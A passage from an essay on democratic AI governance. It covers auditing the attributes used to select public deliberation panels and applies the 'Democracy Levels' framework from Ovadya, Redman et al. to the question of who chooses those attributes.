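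Even if the first panel were chosen by a plain lottery, which needs no list of attributes, the panel's membership would depend on willingness to volunteer, an attribute nobody chose.

An outside auditor could check the panel on attributes that weren't used to stratify it. The OECD recommends independent evaluation for some processes, especially longer ones. For an AI panel, the auditor could ask members about their party, AI use and education in the same words as a national survey, and publish how the panel's answers differ from the survey's.

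In a panel of 40, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. In a pool of 344 volunteers, that threshold falls to about five points, which is why Gill and Lord studied pools rather than panels.

An audit doesn't end the regress, because someone still has to decide what to check. But adding a question to an audit doesn't use up panel seats, so the auditor can accept suggestions from critics and test dozens of attributes. The auditor should publish all the results, since some will look significant by chance. Gill and Lord's study shows that an operator can report an unflattering finding about itself, but outsiders shouldn't have to rely on operators to do so.

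These proposals work better together. For instance, a committee could publish a list of attributes before registration, an auditor could check the pool, and the panel's members could then recommend changes to the list. A developer that wanted a favourable panel would have to influence the committee without the auditor or the members noticing.

### Who holds the decision

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" for describing how much power an organisation has given up over a decision. Two of the authors worked at Meta. The middle column of the table summarises the levels, and the last column applies them to the choice of attributes, which the paper doesn't do.

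| Level | Who holds the decision | Applied to the list of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation decides alone | The developer picks the variables |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the organisation | A public survey ranks the variables and the developer interprets it |
| L2 | The process produces a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it by rules set in advance | A panel writes the list, and the developer can reject only variables that it can't measure or lawfully ask about |
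| L3 | The process makes a binding decision | The developer must use the panel's list if it is feasible |
| L4 | Conditions set in advance trigger binding processes | A ten-point gap in an audit triggers a new panel on the list |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes | Those bodies decide who reviews the list and how often |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at L1, because the forums only inform the company's decisions. They say Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic removed duplicates from the public's principles and changed them slightly, and it later used one clause to train a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues say the project could have reached L2 if rules for accepting or rejecting the principles had been set in advance.

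Those ratings concern what the participants decided. The framework allows one organisation to be at different levels for different decisions, and all these exercises appear to be at L0 on the choice of attributes. The difference could become important if developers give panels more power. A company could promise to obey a panel's vote on medical advice, which would be L3, and still choose by itself between list A and list B.

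Publishing the list leaves the decision at L0, though with more scrutiny. A survey would raise it to L1, and letting one panel set the next panel's criteria would raise it to L2 or L3, depending on whether the developer keeps a veto. A committee is harder to place. The paper puts Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts, at L4 but notes that Meta didn't design it to be representative. A committee that makes binding decisions about attributes could likewise take power from the developer without giving it to the public.

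A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation can bind itself to a poor decision if the process is unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. For a first attempt, L2 with a short list of permitted vetoes is a reasonable choice, because the developer can reject an unworkable variable, but only for a reason it announced beforehand.

The paper also includes a "Democratic System Card", a set of questions for assessing a process. It has questions about whether the people who make the key decisions are representative and whether outsiders can verify how the process worked. Two missing questions would be easy to add: who chose the characteristics on which those people are representative, and who could have overruled that choice.
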